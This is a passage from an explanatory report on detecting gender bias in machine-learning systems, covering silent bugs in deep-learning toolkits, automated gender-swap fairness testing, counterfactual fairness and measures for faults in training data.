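| Specification error | Compare the results with an independent measure of the real aim | Individual results and the independent measure | Prejudice that affects both measures | A health program ranked patients by cost instead of illness (a racial bias) |
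| Oversight failure | Ask for results by gender, or run the missing test | Test records, or permission to use the system | Groups and situations that the new test also leaves out | Face-analysis programs had high overall accuracy but many errors on darker-skinned women |

### How well do tests find silent bugs?

Implementation mistakes are easy to detect only if somebody has written the right test. Silent bugs, which produce wrong results without a crash or an error message, show that this test is often missing. Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, examined 1,168 closed reports about Keras, a widely used toolkit for building machine-learning systems, and identified 77 reproducible silent bugs. In one case, a small model was 100% accurate after training but only 50% accurate after the user saved and reloaded it. Users had reported these bugs,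 so the toolkit's own tests had missed them. Tambon and colleagues add that a user who gets a strange result may blame their own code first.

*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents a tool that runs 18 checks on a model before training. One check replaces the first example in a small batch with a copy of the second and tests whether the results for the other examples change. They should not, because each result should depend only on its own example. The check found a bug in a published image model that made its prediction for one picture depend on the others in the batch. In a hiring system, a similar bug could make a woman's score depend on who else had applied that day.

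Gwardys planted silent bugs in 191 models to evaluate a tool that tests models before they are trained. The models were of kinds not used to develop the tool, and it detected 78% of the bugs. A tool that monitors training detected 48%. But a test of an untrained model could detect at most 3 of 28 real bugs that programmers had described on Stack Overflow, and at most 3 of the 18 real errors released with another tool, TrainCheck. The high score on planted bugs is therefore a poor guide to how many real ones such a tool would find.

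TrainCheck has a better oracle because it learns rules from training runs known to be correct, then checks whether a new run breaks them. According to Gwardys, it detected 18 of 20 real silent errors. *TTrace* (2025) describes a tool for training spread over many chips and reports that the tool found all 11 silent bugs the researchers had reproduced from two software libraries. The tool also found three new bugs, which the chipmaker NVIDIA confirmed. Most of these bugs were already known, and bugs that nobody has found may be harder to detect. Still, TrainCheck's results support the idea that detection depends on having something reliable to compare with.

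None of these experiments measured gender bias. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) points out that silent bugs have no universal standard of correctness, so testers need a separate oracle for each use. For gender bias, someone first has to state a rule, such as "an applicant's title must not affect her score", which a computer can then check thousands of times.

A faulty test can also show a failure that doesn't exist. Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave a reward model pairs of everyday moral choices, and it preferred the acceptable one only 48% of the time, no better than guessing. But about half of the pairs joined unrelated texts, and the prompt did not clearly state the task. With proper pairs and a clear instruction, the same model scored 99.6%. A similar mistake in a test of gender bias could create a false gap or hide a real one.

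### Why outsiders find some biases first

Outsiders who had seen no code discovered several of the best-known gender biases, including those in face-analysis programs and in the delivery of Facebook's job adverts. As far as anyone knows, neither came from an ordinary bug. The public record contains almost no implementation mistakes found by outsiders, which suggests that these are not the easiest failures for outsiders to detect.

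Outsiders can compare results with the right answer only when both are public. A politician's gender is easy to look up, and an advertiser can see what share of an audience is male. In such cases, a large gap is easy to notice, whichever failure produced it. The people who complained about the Apple Card could see the credit limits but couldn't check them, because nobody outside the bank knew what limit a given credit history should bring.

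Outsiders may notice a gap without being able to find its cause. They still cannot say whether the target or the data were at fault in Amazon's recruiting tool, and a bug would be just as hard for them to identify. The ranking therefore applies to people with inside access who are looking for a cause. How easy it is to notice a gap depends more on its size and on who can see the results.

### How automated fairness testing works

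Automated fairness testing uses the gender-swap test to search for discrimination. A program generates an applicant's record, runs it through the system, changes the recorded sex and runs it again. If the decision changes, the program saves the pair as an example of discrimination and looks for more.

Fairness testing has to search because it cannot try every possible record. The datasets in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 quadrillion different records. At a million tests a second, trying every possible record for the largest would take about 130 years.

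A list of failed cases helps a programmer find the fault, but it does not measure how much harm the system does. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) notes that these methods typically report that discriminatory cases exist, without testing whether the gap between groups is statistically significant. Suppose a tool finds 500 failed pairs, most of them describing a 19-year-old with 30 years of experience. The system may never receive such an application. But a system with no gender field would produce no failed pairs, however few women it shortlisted.

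### When gender shows through other facts

Changing only the sex in a person's record can make the record inconsistent. American census records, for example, list both sex and family relationship, such as "husband" or "wife". *FairLay-ML* (Yu, Carreon and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that predicted a high income for a male cleaner who worked 80 hours a week and was listed as a "husband". Changing only his sex lowered the prediction to a low income, but also changing "husband" to "wife" restored the high prediction. The first test had reported discrimination because the system was reacting to the combination of "female" and "husband".

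Yu and colleagues picked 100 test cases at random and adjusted the related facts by hand. The error rates they report, 20.4% and 27.5%, correspond to these counts:

| | No bias after full adjustment | Bias after full adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Simple swap reported bias | 10 | 37 |
| Simple swap reported no bias | 39 | 14 |

The simple swap raised 10 false alarms and missed 14 of the 51 cases in which the fuller test showed bias. A team that relied on the simple swap would waste some time on false alarms, but the missed cases are more serious because nobody would look at them again.

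A weakness of the fuller test is that people disagree about which facts to adjust. Yu and colleagues asked 17 students to turn a man's record into a comparable woman's, and their answers varied a lot. Some thought that a separated person could still count as a husband or wife. In half of the 12 reviews, other students judged that the new person was no longer close to the original. The counts in the table therefore depend partly on the researchers' judgement.

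The survey by Chen and colleagues uses two names for these approaches. "Causal fairness" changes only the sensitive fact, while "counterfactual fairness" also changes whatever depends on it. If *f* is the system's decision and *x* stands for a man's other recorded facts, the comparisons are:

causal fairness: *f*(*x*, man) = *f*(*x*, woman)

counterfactual fairness: *f*(*x*, man) = *f*(*x*′, woman)

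Here *x*′ stands for what those facts would have been if he had been a woman. Replacing "husband" with "wife" is easy, but working out whether he would have had fewer years of experience is much harder, because nobody can observe his career as a woman. The tester has to assume a theory of how gender affects careers, and the result can be no more reliable than that theory.

Researchers have tried several compromises. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) flips the protected attribute and updates related ones to match. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), which studies credit, looks for real people from another group with similar finances. This avoids inventing people who could not exist, but it assumes that the financial facts are a fair basis for comparison. The New York regulator made the same assumption in its analysis.

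Developers can also look for facts that reveal gender, such as the hobbies in the CVs that Tan and colleagues tested. Most employers could do without the hobbies, but education and working hours may also reveal gender, and they matter for the job. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) proposes adjusting facts that reveal gender instead of deleting them, but notes that developers have no clear way to decide how strong a link to a protected group is too strong.

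*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) audited a system trained on census records for individual biased decisions and corrected every one it flagged. Women's selection rate rose from 0.078 to 0.449 of men's, still well below the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule. The study attributes the remaining gap to facts such as education and hours worked, which the audit treated as legitimate although they are correlated with gender.

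The remaining gap does not show that the audit missed biased decisions, because it could come from real differences in income. In these census records, about 11% of women and 31% of men had high incomes, so a system that predicted every income correctly would have a ratio of only about 0.36. The corrected system's ratio was higher. The income differences may reflect unfair pay, but no comparison of the system's individual decisions can reveal that.

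### Has anyone compared the causes directly?

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a second experiment by Ceccon and colleagues, who planted three kinds of fault in data and built a measure to detect each one:

- Too few women: the share of men in the data minus the share of women. In the census records this is 68% − 32%, or 36 percentage points.
- Wrong labels for women: how much better a model tells positive cases from negative ones among men than among women.
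- Facts that reveal gender: how accurately a model can guess a person's gender from everything else in the record.

On nearly all the datasets, each measure rose with the fault it was meant to detect and hardly changed with the other two. The exception was the label measure, which barely responded on a set of American criminal records. This means insiders can sometimes tell one cause from another using only the data they already have.

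The label measure probably detects careless mistakes better than consistent prejudice. The researchers chose at random which women's labels to change, which made those labels harder to predict. If managers marked down every woman in the same way, the labels would be easy to predict. A model that predicted all of them correctly would bring the measure to zero despite the prejudice. Ceccon and colleagues warn that biased labels can easily go undetected when the test data contain the same bias, and they recommend collecting several different labels. They also set no threshold for how much bias is too much, and accept that it may not be possible to tell distorted data from real differences between groups using such numbers.

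All three faults are in the data. The experiment included no code bugs or missing checks, so it cannot show whether those are easier or harder to detect than a bad label.

Engineers in other fields use failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists the ways a system could fail and scores each for how often it happens, how serious it is and how likely it is to go unnoticed. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies the method to software that looks for disease in medical scans. It rates a hardware failure as rare and very unlikely to go unnoticed, but gives another cause of wrong predictions a score of 10 because people would probably not detect it.

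According to the paper, such scores are best based on data, but teams often have to rely on judgement. An employer could score the possible causes of gender bias in the same way. The scores for oversight failures would be the least reliable, because the team would be estimating how likely it was to miss something it had not thought to check.
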